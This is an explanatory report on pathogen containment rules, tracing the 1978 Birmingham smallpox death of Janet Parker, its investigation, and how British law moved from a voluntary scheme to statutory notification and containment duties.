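# Laboratory accidents and the tightening of pathogen containment rules, compared with the response to AI incidents

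## What are pathogen containment rules, and what would count as tightening them?

Pathogen containment is the combination of equipment, building design and working practice that keeps a dangerous microbe from reaching laboratory staff or the public. Containment rules set how much of each a laboratory needs for a given kind of work. Some are a laboratory's own instructions to its staff, and others are laws enforced through inspections and fines. A laboratory escape is any event in which a pathogen leaves its intended containment, whether or not anyone falls ill. The term covers the smallpox infection that killed Janet Parker in Birmingham in 1978 and the anthrax and H5N1 bird flu mishaps at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014.

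Whether laboratory escapes lead to stricter rules depends a good deal on what counts as a rule and what counts as stricter.

### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories grade their work from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4, and each level adds precautions to those of the level below. CDC, the federal public health agency, teaches laboratory workers the levels with one or two example microbes for each. *Preclinical coronavirus studies and pathology* (Baxter and Montgomery, 2022) describes the equipment that goes with them.

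| Level | Example | Danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Rarely causes disease in healthy adults | Open bench, a door, a sink, surfaces that wipe clean |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Moderate; mostly through cuts, splashes or swallowing | Extra care with sharps; a ventilated cabinet for work that may splash |
| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Serious or lethal disease through breathing it in | All work in a cabinet or other sealed device; respirators; limited entry; air that flows inward |
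| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Often fatal, typically with no vaccine or treatment to hand | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air; often a separate building |

The large step is from BSL-2 to BSL-3, and specialists reserve the term "high containment" for the top two levels, BSL-3 and BSL-4. Training one person for BSL-3 work can cost up to $7,000. BSL-4 laboratories have two backups for critical systems such as air handling, and according to Baxter and Montgomery, the United States has only 12 of these laboratories, operating or planned.

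A biosafety level (BSL) is set for a particular piece of work, and the microbe is only one factor. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* cautions that a microbe from the third of the four American risk groups does not automatically need a BSL-3 laboratory. The laboratory director chooses the level after assessing what people will do with the microbe.

British law ties a microbe's hazard classification more closely to the containment it requires. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, approves a list that sorts microbes into four hazard groups. An advisory committee prepares the list, weighing how likely a microbe is to cause disease, how easily it would spread in the community, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026) matches each group to a containment level, so the tuberculosis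 bacterium, in group 3, normally needs containment level 3. A laboratory that wants to treat a weakened strain as less dangerous generally has to agree its risk assessment with HSE first.

### Barriers around the work and barriers around the room

Primary barriers are placed at the hazard itself. The most common is the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated box with a partly open front. Fans draw air inward past the worker's arms and push it out through a filter, so droplets from a spill stay inside. The strictest kind of cabinet is gas-tight, with filters on the incoming air and two sets of filters on the outgoing air. A BSL-4 suit puts the barrier around the person instead. The air pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so if the fabric tears, air flows out and keeps pathogens from getting in.

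Secondary barriers surround the room and protect the neighbours when a tube breaks or a cabinet fails. Ventilation keeps the air pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so air flows in when someone opens the door. Filters in the exhaust ducts clean the air before it leaves the building, and airlocks and waste-water treatment block the other escape routes.

How much containment depends on the room varies with the laboratory's design. In a suit laboratory, the suit protects the worker and the cabinets mainly stop samples from contaminating each other, so the public's protection depends on air pressure and filters. Laboratories have adopted this arrangement worldwide, but parts of it are disputed, for example in the paper *Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories*.

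Neither sort of barrier does much good if people work carelessly. UNC ranks strict adherence to standard technique as the most important element of containment, above any equipment. In *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Ross and Harper (2023) discuss a review of accidents reported worldwide between 2000 and 2021. Nearly 70 per cent of the known causes were errors of procedure, such as the wrong protective equipment, poor technique or inadequate training. Patchy reporting makes the exact share unreliable, but it is still a good reason to count rules about training or record-keeping as containment rules, just as much as rules about air filters.

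### Select agents, inactivation and gain-of-function research

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the US government considers a potentially severe threat to public health or agriculture. Possessing, using or transferring one therefore requires federal registration. The list of select agents includes every BSL-4 pathogen but only some BSL-3 pathogens, such as the anthrax bacterium but not the tuberculosis bacterium.

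Inactivation is treatment, for instance with heat or formalin, that kills a pathogen so that staff can handle the sample at a lower biosafety level. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins*, the select agent regulations stop applying to a sample once a laboratory has put it through a validated procedure and confirmed the result with a viability test. "Validated" means that the laboratory has its own data showing that the method works; the program leaves responsibility for the result with whoever holds the material. A mistake at this step is unusually dangerous because colleagues who believe the pathogen is dead will handle the sample at an ordinary bench, without any of the containment barriers.

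Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The policy dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The US government halted funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses from October 2014 to December 2017.

### The four forces a rule can have

The weakest containment rules are those a laboratory sets for itself. A director or a university writes them, staff who break them answer to their employer, and the employer can change them at any time. UNC expects each laboratory to develop or adopt such a manual. British laboratories also write local rules, but they base them on a risk assessment required by the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH).

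The main official guidance in the United States is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The manual first appeared in 1984. Its editors stress in the foreword that it "remains an advisory document", but acknowledge that some people use it as if it were regulation. British guidance comes from HSE and its advisory committee on dangerous pathogens. Following it is also optional, but a laboratory that does so will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it. Guidance therefore carries more weight in Britain, because it is backed by a statute.

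A third kind of rule is a condition of funding, and the American system relies heavily on NIH for these. Any institution that takes NIH money and works with recombinant genetic material (DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together) at BSL-3 or BSL-4 must employ a biological safety officer, who oversees inspections and reports problems. An institution that ignores such a condition puts its grants at risk, but the condition does not bind anyone who does not take the money. Rose Hadshar, who surveyed biological safety standards in 2023 for the consultancy Arb Research, found that this gap mattered less than critics had feared in the case of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. Companies followed them voluntarily, and by one organiser's recollection more faithfully than most universities, partly because they feared protests from the towns around their plants. The gap still exists in law,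 and Hadshar says a rich American could legally make a dangerous flu strain in the basement so long as the purpose was peaceful. British funders can also attach terms to their grants, but COSHH applies to employers whoever pays for the work, so less depends on the funder.

The strongest containment rules are laws backed by inspections and penalties. In the United States, Congress passed the statutes on select agents, and the federal health and agriculture departments write the detailed regulations and run the inspections. According to CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, the programme can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, which stops the work, and violations can bring civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. Outside the select agent list, American oversight is fragmented. Baxter and Montgomery name ten federal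 agencies involved with high-containment laboratories, none of which is in overall charge.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does most of this. It enforces the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health (COSHH) regulations, and laboratories must notify it when they first work with hazardous microbes on their premises, according to NetRegs' *working with pathogens in laboratories protecting your workforce*. HSE also licenses work on certain animal pathogens. The University of Glasgow tells its researchers to expect an application, a risk assessment and possibly an inspection before they get a licence.

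In this report, a binding rule is one that has the force of law or is a condition of funding. Guidance and a laboratory's own practices are not binding, even when they are sensible and widely followed.

### The ratchet and the five tests

In a ratchet, each incident leads to tighter rules that nobody later loosens. The American select agent rules look like a ratchet. Hadshar recounts how Congress ordered controls on transfers in 1996, after a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. Both incidents were deliberate, though, and a legislature may not respond to an accident in the same way.

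Rules can also loosen. In the 1970s biologists halted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and saw NIH turn these into guidelines in 1976. When the research turned out not to be especially risky, NIH relaxed the guidelines step by step, as their instigators had intended. In 2026 HSE moved SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, from hazard group 3 down to group 2, in the same edition of its list that put polio viruses 1 and 3 into group 3. Such loosening may be reasonable, but it means that a rule's existence in the year after an accident is poor evidence that the tightening will last.

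Five tests separate a real tightening from an apparent one:

1. Is the new rule binding? A law or a funding condition passes. New guidance or a new company policy does not.
2. Does it reach beyond the laboratory that failed? That laboratory nearly always changes something. The test is whether others doing the same work must change too.
3. Does someone independent check it? An outside inspector who can see the records and stop the work passes. A form that the laboratory signs about itself does not.
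4. Did it last? The rule, or one at least as strict, should still be in force years later. For a recent rule the only honest answer is that it is too early to tell.
5. Would it have come without the accident? Useful evidence includes drafts that predate the accident, similar rules in countries that had no accident, and the reasons officials gave at the time. This is the hardest test, and the answer is usually a judgement of likelihood.

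The tests measure strictness, not safety. Ross and Harper point out that many current biosafety practices have no evidence behind them, and they doubt the value of tighter regulation that nobody enforces or that misses the core problem. A laboratory can also become safer without a new rule. The tests apply equally well to the rules of a company that trains AI models, because nothing in them is specific to microbes.

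In an invented case, a university laboratory in Ohio works with tuberculosis bacteria at BSL-3. A technician heats a rack of samples to kill the bacteria, unaware that the heating block is running twenty degrees too cool, and carries the rack to an ordinary laboratory next door. Three people breathe in live bacteria and one falls ill. The university orders its staff to hold back every batch until a portion has failed to grow in culture, which takes weeks for tuberculosis. A year later, the agency that funds the laboratory writes the same requirement into all its grants and requires each university to certify compliance every year. Four years after that, following complaints about delays, the agency exempts any sample that staff have heated by a standard published method.

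The university's own order fails the first two tests, since it is internal policy and covers one campus. The grant condition is binding and reaches every university with a grant from the agency, though not companies that pay for their own research. It fails the test of independent checking because the universities certify their own compliance. The condition is still in force on paper, but the exemption covers the kind of sample that caused the accident, so a fair assessor would say it fails the test of lasting. On the fifth test, if an agency committee had circulated a draft of the requirement two years before anyone fell ill, the accident probably brought the rule forward rather than created it. An assessor looking at the case after one year would have seen an accident followed by a stricter national rule, but after five years little of that rule is left except the annual form.

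## How did Janet Parker catch smallpox in Birmingham in 1978?

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox on 11 September 1978. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia eleven months earlier, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was about to certify that the world was free of the disease. Parker's studio was in the medical school's Anatomy Department. Henry Bedson, the professor of medical microbiology, ran a laboratory on the floor below, where he kept and studied the smallpox virus.

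The main account of the case is Shooter (1980), *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*. Professor R. A. Shooter led a team that the government appointed on 30 August, while Parker was still alive. The team could not interview Parker or Bedson.

### The outbreak by date

Parker first felt ill on Friday 11 August, with a headache and muscle pains, but went to work. She improved on the Saturday, felt worse on the Sunday, and had a rash by the Tuesday or Wednesday. Her doctor prescribed an antibiotic. Two days later his practice partner took the rash for a reaction to the antibiotic and stopped the drug. Neither doctor could have known that she worked near a smallpox laboratory. Bedson's staff had cards to give their doctors explaining this, but the staff upstairs did not.

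On 21 August Parker moved to her parents' house. On 24 August their doctor sent her to hospital, where staff suspected smallpox. That evening Bedson, whose laboratory diagnosed the disease for the region, examined fluid from her blisters under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles typical of pox viruses. By ten o'clock she was in an isolation hospital, and the next day the authorities ordered the laboratory to close.

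Health officials then traced everyone who might have met her. *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign, puts the number at about 290. Officials vaccinated all of them and kept them under watch at home. Shooter reports over 300 people in quarantine. Eight people with mild fevers or rashes went into hospital as a precaution, and none had smallpox. Fourteen countries began demanding vaccination certificates, eight from all travellers from the United Kingdom and six from people who had recently been in Birmingham.

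Parker's mother, Hilda Whitcomb, was vaccinated on the day of the diagnosis but still developed smallpox on 7 September. Her illness was mild and she left hospital on 22 September. She is the last person known to have caught the disease. Parker's father, aged 77, had a fever but no rash, and died of a heart attack on 5 September. Parker's illness and the reaction of the press and public had acutely distressed Bedson. According to Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021), he injured himself at home on 1 September and died five days later.

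### Evidence that the virus came from the laboratory

With no smallpox anywhere else, the laboratory was the obvious place to look, but the investigators also checked other possible sources. A vaccinated colleague might have had a case too mild to notice, or Parker might have caught a pox virus from a monkey she had photographed for the Anatomy Department. The investigators tested blood from 90 staff and all 200 animals in the department's primate colony and found no evidence that either was the source. Virus might also have survived in the studio since 1966, when an earlier photographer caught smallpox there, but that photographer had variola minor, the milder form of the disease, and Parker had variola major.

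The best evidence was the strain of the virus. K. R. Dumbell, of the smallpox laboratory at St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London, compared virus from Parker and her mother with the strains that Bedson's staff had been using. Both samples were indistinguishable from the Abid strain, which came from a three-year-old boy in Pakistan in 1970. Dumbell's laboratory had sent Abid to Birmingham in May 1978, and the Birmingham laboratory's records show when its staff worked with it.

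| Date in 1978 | Work with the Abid strain | Days before Parker fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Infected eggs with it | 21 |
| 24 July | Harvested virus from the eggs | 18 |
| 25 July | Infected cell cultures | 17 |
| 28 July | Harvested the cultures and measured the virus | 14 |
| 1 August | Labelled it with radioactive sulphur | 10 |

Smallpox symptoms appear 7 to 17 days after infection, usually 10 to 12. Parker's began on 11 August, so she must have caught the virus between 25 July and 4 August, most probably between 30 July and 1 August. The investigators concluded that she was probably infected in the last week of July.

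### Objects, hands or air

The laboratory had an inner room, eight feet square, for smallpox work, and a larger outer room for work on animal pox viruses. Staff relied on the fan of a biosafety cabinet in the inner room to draw air in from the outer room. Service ducts full of pipes ran up through the building behind badly fitting panels. One duct connected the outer room to a little-used room with a telephone in the Anatomy Department, directly above and about eight feet away.

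The investigators found no sign that Parker had ever entered the laboratory, so they looked at how the virus could have reached her. Contaminated equipment was the least likely route. Parker did no photography for Bedson's department, and the only shared item the team could trace was a device for separating proteins, which an anatomy student used to borrow. He had not borrowed it since June, and nobody had used it with live virus.

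Transmission through another person was more plausible. A member of Bedson's department went into the outer room on most days, sometimes without a laboratory coat, and did not wash on leaving. In the last week of July this person visited Parker once or perhaps twice to ask about a method of making photographic prints. Nobody could establish whether the visitor had come straight from the laboratory on either occasion. The visitor was vaccinated against smallpox every two years, so could have carried the virus on hands or clothes without falling ill.

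To test the air route, the team released tracers in the laboratory and looked for them elsewhere in the building. With the inner door shut and the cabinet fan running, air flowed into the inner room as intended. When the door was open, air flowed out, and some of the tracer reached the telephone room upstairs. Running the fan greatly reduced the amount that got there, but some still did. The team also found that a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed, blew air from its place in the outer room towards the duct a few feet away.

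Parker's own telephone could not make outside calls, so she used that one several times a day to order photographic supplies before the department's accounting year ended on 31 July. Only two other people were known to use it, both very occasionally. The team concluded that the duct was the most probable route because it "seems to be the one route that could have selectively affected her". Tracer also reached the corridor outside the laboratory, but many people, some of them unvaccinated, walked along it and none fell ill.

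This argument for why one person fell ill and others did not is not strong. Shooter remarks elsewhere in the report that smallpox "attacks capriciously those exposed to it", so the good health of everyone else in the corridor does not prove much. Some specialists who had worked with the virus doubted that ordinary laboratory work could put enough of it into the air, and the investigators knew of no proven case of airborne spread from laboratory cultures. Their precedent was a hospital in Meschede, West Germany, where in 1970 a patient on the ground floor infected others on the two floors above, but the source there was an infected patient rather than a dish of cells. They also conceded that a large dose, whether by air or contact, seemed to require an accident that nobody had noticed or remembered.

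### How the staff worked

The evidence of poor practice is much stronger, because it comes from the staff's own descriptions of their work. The laboratory's written rules required staff to do all open work with smallpox in the cabinet. But the cabinet was too small, so they drew infected fluid out of culture dishes on the open bench beside it, as many as 90 dishes in a session. The suction device had no air filter.

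Staff also walked in and out of the inner room while working, since the incubators, freezer and centrifuge were all in the outer room. They kept on the gowns and gloves they had worn while handling smallpox, and carried infected eggs and cultures without sealed containers. The gowns were sterilised once a week instead of after each use. The investigators thought these practices could have heavily contaminated the outer room, so that the inner room's fan and door gave little protection.

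The cabinet in the smallpox room worked well, its filter was effective, and the sterilisers reached temperatures far above those needed to kill the virus. Bedson had regularly vaccinated everyone on his own floor but not people in the rest of the building, although the university had decided in 1973 to offer vaccination to every department in the medical school. Parker was last vaccinated in 1966, and full protection lasts only about two years.

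Supervision had lapsed as Bedson's other duties grew. He became acting head of his department in October 1975, and the researcher who did much of the smallpox work said that he had never supervised her while she handled the live virus. A trainee technician who had come straight from school was working with smallpox after nine months. Bedson was also the safety officer for his own laboratory and, from 1977, chairman of the university committee that oversaw dangerous microbes. The committee had last met in February 1977. When the university inspected its microbiology departments in 1975, Bedson was one of the inspectors.

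The laboratory's coming closure increased the danger. WHO wanted fewer laboratories to hold smallpox virus, and in September 1977 it told Bedson that his would not be among them. Bedson proposed to stop smallpox work at the end of 1978, and WHO agreed. His staff were looking for better ways to tell pox viruses apart, which required large amounts of virus, and they had already tripled their smallpox work by March 1977. In May 1978 they took in 22 more strains from London, including Abid, and hurried to finish before the deadline. The investigators estimated that the pace of work then rose "perhaps by as much as tenfold". The closure would have removed the hazard, but nobody tightened the precautions in the meantime.

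### What the inspectors knew

Officials had looked at the laboratory twice. The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, an expert panel that advised the government on which laboratories could handle the most dangerous microbes, began work in 1975 in response to a smallpox escape in London that killed two people. Its inspector spent half a day in Birmingham in February 1976. He saw that the laboratory lacked the airlock, shower and changing room that the recommended code required, but he advised approval. He was impressed by Bedson's reputation, the vaccination programme and the promise that a few named people would do the work under Bedson's personal supervision.

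The inspector saw no smallpox work during his visit. He did not ask about cell cultures, go through the code's requirements item by item, or notice the duct panel in the smallpox room. The panel of experts accepted his advice, and the health department approved the laboratory in September 1976 on condition that it seek fresh clearance for any significant change in staff, facilities or work. The laboratory never did, and nobody came back to check. Four of the six members of Shooter's team also sat on the advisory group, which is a reason for caution about their independence, though they concluded that the group had given the wrong advice.

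WHO had much more warning. Bedson wrote in March 1978 that his facilities "in no way match" the standards WHO had issued the previous year. An official replied that "the expected benefit of your work far exceeds the minimal risk". WHO inspectors visited on 4 May and reported "considerable reservations". Bedson answered that the risk must be minimal, partly because his work had been shrinking since 1973, but the investigators found that it had not been shrinking. In its next letter, dated 1 August, WHO called on him to upgrade the laboratory or end smallpox work "at the earliest possible date". According to the investigators, he received it on 24 August, the day he identified the virus in Parker's blisters.

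Neither WHO nor Bedson had sent the WHO inspectors' findings to the British health department or the university. The inspectors had missed the duct and the open-bench work, but someone with the power to stop the laboratory's work could have acted on what they did report.

### The photographer of 1966

A 23-year-old photographer who worked in the same studio as Parker fell ill with smallpox on 18 February 1966. He was probably the first case in an outbreak of variola minor. Shooter counted 73 infections in the West Midlands, while *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries* gives 72 across the Midlands and Wales. Nobody died. Doctors did not recognise the disease until April because many early cases looked like chickenpox or influenza.

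At the time people assumed the infection had come from abroad. Smallpox was still common in many countries, and the photographer had friends in immigrant communities, though he could not recall any of them being ill with it. The university held no formal inquiry, and an American observer noted that nobody had looked into a possible link through the ventilation. But the head of the department invited two outside experts to look at the laboratory, and both were satisfied with its precautions.

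Twelve years later, Shooter's team found that the laboratory had infected thirty culture dishes with variola minor on 7 February 1966, eleven days before the photographer fell ill, and harvested them on 10 February. At the time, staff did all their smallpox work on open benches. The photographer used to visit friends in a room above the laboratory, and a service duct ran between the two floors, though the former head of department remembered having its panels sealed.

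The team thought he had probably caught the virus from the laboratory but could not prove it, because the methods of the day could not tell the laboratory's strain from the one in the outbreak. WHO's history lists the outbreak only as a suspected laboratory escape. If it was an escape, nobody had identified it as one, so the laboratory faced no new restrictions.

### The prosecution and the dispute over the route

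HSE began proceedings against the university before the investigators had finished. In December 1978 David Ennals, the Secretary of State for Social Services, said in a written answer (Hansard, *Smallpox Birmingham*) that he could not publish their report until the case was over. When he made a statement to the Commons in January 1979, the Speaker barred any reference to the university's role, according to Hansard.

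Witnesses at the hearing strongly disputed the report's account of events and its criticisms. The Birmingham magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university took the dismissal to mean that it was not at all at fault and that much of the report was substantially incorrect. The government published the report in July 1980, with a foreword by Ennals's successor, Patrick Jenkin, that acknowledged "the persisting uncertainty" about how the outbreak had happened.

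It is hard to tell what the magistrates' decision implies about the virus's route without knowing their reasons. They may have disbelieved the duct theory, or they may have decided that the university had met its legal duties however the virus got out.

Mark Pallen, a microbiologist, suggested forty years later in his book *The Last Days of Smallpox* that Parker probably went into one of the pox laboratories on a visit that nobody mentioned to the investigators. That would resemble the London escape of 1973, in which a technician from another laboratory caught smallpox after watching colleagues harvest the virus. Pallen draws on what someone close to the events implied to him long afterwards. No witness reported such a visit in 1978, though anyone who had let an unvaccinated colleague in would have had good reason to keep quiet. The investigators believed that Parker had never been in the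 laboratory, and staff told them that they turned away unvaccinated casual visitors. But someone had once found the laboratory unlocked and empty, and people regularly wandered through the corridor outside.

The incubation period also casts doubt on the duct theory, or at least on the version Shooter emphasised. The report notes that Parker placed unusually many telephone orders on 25 July and that staff were handling Abid on 24 and 25 July. But 24 July is too early for an illness that began on 11 August, and 25 July is at the extreme limit of 17 days. The work on 28 July and 1 August fits better, and Parker was still using the telephone every day. Virus that had settled on a surface could also have become airborne later. The dates are therefore stronger evidence against infection on 25 July than against the duct itself, and they fit infection through a laboratory visit or a contaminated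 hand equally well.

The virus almost certainly came from the laboratory, and Pallen also traces it there. How it reached Parker remains unknown, but the route affects what should have changed. If it travelled through the duct, the building was at fault. If a colleague carried it upstairs, the medical school needed better hygiene and vaccination for everyone there. If Parker walked into the laboratory, it needed a locked door.

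## What did the Birmingham death change in British law?

When Janet Parker fell ill, no British law specifically required a laboratory to tell the government that it held smallpox virus. Bedson's laboratory worked under a voluntary scheme, which officials had set up after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973. In 1981 ministers made notification a legal duty. Some of that change may have come from the London outbreak rather than Parker's death.

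### The London outbreak of 1973

The technician who caught smallpox in London worked at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. On 16 March 1973 doctors who suspected meningitis or glandular fever admitted her to an open ward. She stayed there for a week before anyone suspected smallpox, and officials took another 12 days to trace two visitors to the ward, Thomas Hurley and his wife. Both caught the disease and died. Barbara Castle, then Secretary of State for Social Services, gave this account to the Commons when she published the findings of a committee of inquiry under the barrister P. J. Cox (Hansard, 1974).

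The Cox committee wanted a permanent body of experts that would list the most dangerous pathogens, keep a public register of the laboratories that worked with them, write a code of practice and have the power to prevent hazardous work that did not follow it. The government accepted the main recommendations in principle. But a working party under Sir George Godber, the former Chief Medical Officer, had proposed a milder scheme in which laboratories would report their work voluntarily and in confidence. Castle welcomed that proposal on the day she published the Cox report.

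When Godber's group began, there was no agreed list of dangerous microbes and no full list of the laboratories that held them. The group sent out a questionnaire and drew up a list, Category A, of 39 microbes that no laboratory should knowingly hold without authorisation. Five of them mainly threatened people: the smallpox, Lassa fever, Marburg and rabies viruses, and a herpes virus of monkeys. Of the establishments that replied, 115 held at least one Category A microbe and 19 held smallpox.

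In its May 1975 report, which Shooter quotes, the working party accepted that control "could only be voluntary in the first instance" but said that statutory powers would later have to reinforce it.

### An advisory group without powers

The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, whose inspector approved of Bedson's laboratory, came out of Godber's proposals and had 18 members. It could only advise the health department, which made the decisions, though in practice the department would have rejected its advice only in exceptional circumstances. Neither could compel a laboratory to take part. The group's handbook of October 1976 said only that ministers hoped the heads of laboratories "will be able to co-operate". The department had not re-inspected any of the laboratories it had approved, including Birmingham.

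The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 required employers to protect their staff and the public, and HSE's inspectors could enforce any relevant precautions that the advisory group recommended. But HSE only sent observers to the group's meetings, and the group's own inspector reported on Birmingham in 1976. In January 1979 the MP Bob Cryer asked why the inspectorate had apparently not used its powers before Parker's illness. According to Hansard, Ennals, the Secretary of State, did not answer that point.

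Shooter blamed the group's wrong advice on three things: it did not know how the laboratory worked, it did not foresee that the work would change after the inspection, and it misused its discretion. The safety code allowed the group to relax a requirement where the hazard was lower or the laboratory met the same aim in another way. Many experts believed that careful, vaccinated staff could handle smallpox safely without the airlock and shower that work on Lassa fever would require, so the group did not insist on them. Shooter agreed that no virus would have escaped if Bedson's staff had followed their own rules. But an airlock and shower would have made it much harder for staff to fall into bad habits, and he concluded that skill should not replace physical barriers.

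The scheme also depended on a small circle of specialists. Bedson belonged to the advisory group and had played a major part in writing its code for pox viruses. Both his laboratory and St Mary's Hospital Medical School disregarded the arrangements. When St Mary's sent him the 22 extra strains in May 1978, nobody told the group, and St Mary's did not get the required confirmation from his laboratory.

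### Shooter's recommendations

On 21 December 1978 Ennals sent copies of the report to the university, HSE, WHO and several trade unions (Hansard (1979)). Clive Jenkins, who led one of the unions, passed it to the press, so its contents were public long before it was officially published. On 24 January 1979 Ennals told the Commons that the government accepted the substance of the report and would give the voluntary arrangements legal force.

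| Shooter's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1. Inspectors should use a detailed checklist, read laboratory records and interview staff | HSE inspectors joined the inspections; ministers replaced the advisory group in 1981 |
| 2. The group should relax its code only where other measures are equally safe | Regulations in force from 1995 set a minimum containment level for each hazard group |
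| 3. Re-inspect all Category A laboratories immediately | Under way by January 1979 |
| 4. Make notification compulsory and reconsider how laboratories get approval | Notification became a legal duty in 1981; Ennals also proposed licences, but the 1994 regulations did not include them |
| 5. Review each laboratory every year and have it report significant changes | Ennals accepted the annual review; the 1994 regulations made reporting changes a duty but set no yearly inspection |
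| 6. WHO should work more closely with governments on the laboratories it deals with | Ennals said in January 1979 that the government had acted on this |
| 7. Birmingham University should inspect its microbiology departments regularly | The university said that it no longer held Category A pathogens and would seek clearance before acquiring any |
| 8. It should put non-academic staff on its pathogens committee | Employees' representatives gained five seats on the new national committee |
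| 9. Universities should monitor their departments' dealings with outside safety bodies | Ennals asked the heads of all Category A laboratories to consider the report; the later notification duty falls on the employer |
| 10. The university should train and supervise staff properly before they handle pathogens | The 1994 regulations require employers to train anyone whose work may expose them |
| 11. Move the last British smallpox laboratory, at St Mary's, out of crowded London | Smallpox work there had stopped, and ministers discussed moving it |

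The re-inspections had the quickest effect. In November 1978 the health minister Roland Moyle told MPs that "everything possible is being done" to keep precautions satisfactory at laboratories handling dangerous microbes (Hansard 1978). Two months later Ennals reported that inspectors had found some laboratories where safety procedures needed improving, and that those laboratories had acted at once. The Microbiological Research Establishment at Porton Down, which handled equally deadly viruses for which there was no vaccine, passed without criticism.

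Moving the smallpox laboratory was more contentious. Patrick Jenkin, then an opposition spokesman, quoted the laboratory's head, Professor Dumbell, as calling the risk at St Mary's vanishingly small. David Penhaligon, a Cornish MP, said that what was unsafe in a city was also unsafe in the countryside. Shooter argued that fewer people would need vaccination at an isolated site, and smallpox vaccination occasionally kills. Governments later gathered the world's declared smallpox stocks in two repositories, in the United States and Russia.

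### From a voluntary scheme to law

Ennals did not need a new Act of Parliament, because the 1974 Act already allowed ministers to make regulations. Even so, consultations were still going on in July 1980, after Jenkin had succeeded him. The Health and Safety (Dangerous Pathogens) Regulations made the promised notification duty law in 1981.

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens replaced the old group in the same year and held its first meeting in June. Ministers gave it ten medical and scientific members, five from employers and five from employees, according to Hansard (1981). The chairman, David Tyrrell, had served on Shooter's team. The committee still only gives advice, including to HSE on general laboratory standards, and HSE kept the job of inspecting laboratories. One of the committee's first tasks was to classify pathogens comprehensively.

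In January 1995 the UK Government's *Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 1994* replaced the 1981 regulations and brought microbes under the same law as chemicals and dust. Employers had to give HSE 30 days' notice before they first stored or used any microbe from hazard groups 2, 3 or 4 at particular premises. The notice had to include the risk assessment, the planned precautions and the qualifications of the person responsible for safety. If the work changed substantially, the employer had to tell HSE straight away. Diagnostic laboratories were exempt from some of these requirements, since they cannot know in advance what a patient's sample contains.

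Several of the 1994 requirements cover failings that Shooter had found. Nobody had tested the filters of the cabinet in Bedson's outer room since the university bought it in 1966, and the regulations require tests of exhaust ventilation at least every 14 months. Staff in the Anatomy Department could not recall being offered vaccination, and employers must now make effective vaccines available, where appropriate, to employees who may be exposed. In 1977 a member of Bedson's staff dropped a tray of dishes containing vaccinia, the virus used as smallpox vaccine, and the department's accident records did not mention it. The regulations require staff to report immediately any accident that may have released a microbe capable of causing severe disease, which would include a spill of smallpox.

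Breaking the regulations is an offence under the 1974 Act, and a Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine. In 1979 magistrates could impose only much smaller fines, and the Birmingham MP Jeff Rooker predicted that a "tinpot prosecution" of the university might end in a £1,000 fine. The 1994 regulations also gave employers a defence if they could prove that they had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

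Prison sentences for failing to declare pathogens came from a different law, the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. It requires those in charge of premises to notify the authorities before holding listed pathogens or toxins. Failing to do so can bring up to five years in prison, according to the UK Government's *Notifying your intention to hold pathogens and toxins* (2014). As with the American select agent rules, the harsher penalties came from fear of deliberate attack.

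### How the change does on the five tests

Notification has been a legal duty since the 1981 regulations, and minimum containment levels became mandatory in 1995. Before 1995, containment standards for microbes were guidance, although an employer who ignored them risked prosecution under the general duties of the 1974 Act.

The 1981 regulations also applied to laboratories that had never had an accident, and the 1994 regulations extended notification to anyone storing or using certain especially dangerous microbes, whether at work or not. Crown immunity left one large gap at the start. Doug Hoyle, an MP and president of Jenkins's union, pointed out in 1979 that it would have prevented HSE from prosecuting if the laboratory had belonged to the National Health Service. Ennals acknowledged the immunity but insisted that government bodies took HSE's orders seriously. Animal pathogens remained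 under separate legislation. HSE has inspected work with them only since 2008, after the foot-and-mouth escape at Pirbright, and HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* reports that legal complexities have so far blocked attempts to create a single framework.

The independent checking that resulted is good but less complete than Ennals had promised. HSE is independent of the laboratories and can order work to stop. The licensing system would have gone further by requiring approval before a laboratory began work. The 1994 regulations instead let an employer start once the 30 days had passed, unless HSE intervened. In that respect they were less strict than the voluntary scheme, in which an expert group considered each Category A laboratory before the department approved it. Ennals had warned that excessive protection could damage diagnosis and research, which may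 help to explain the lighter system.

A notification system also relies on the laboratory to report accurately, which Bedson had not done under the old scheme. The legal duty now falls on the employer, so a university has a strong reason to find out what its professors are doing. But if the university does not know that a research student has begun growing ten times as much virus, HSE is unlikely to know either until it inspects.

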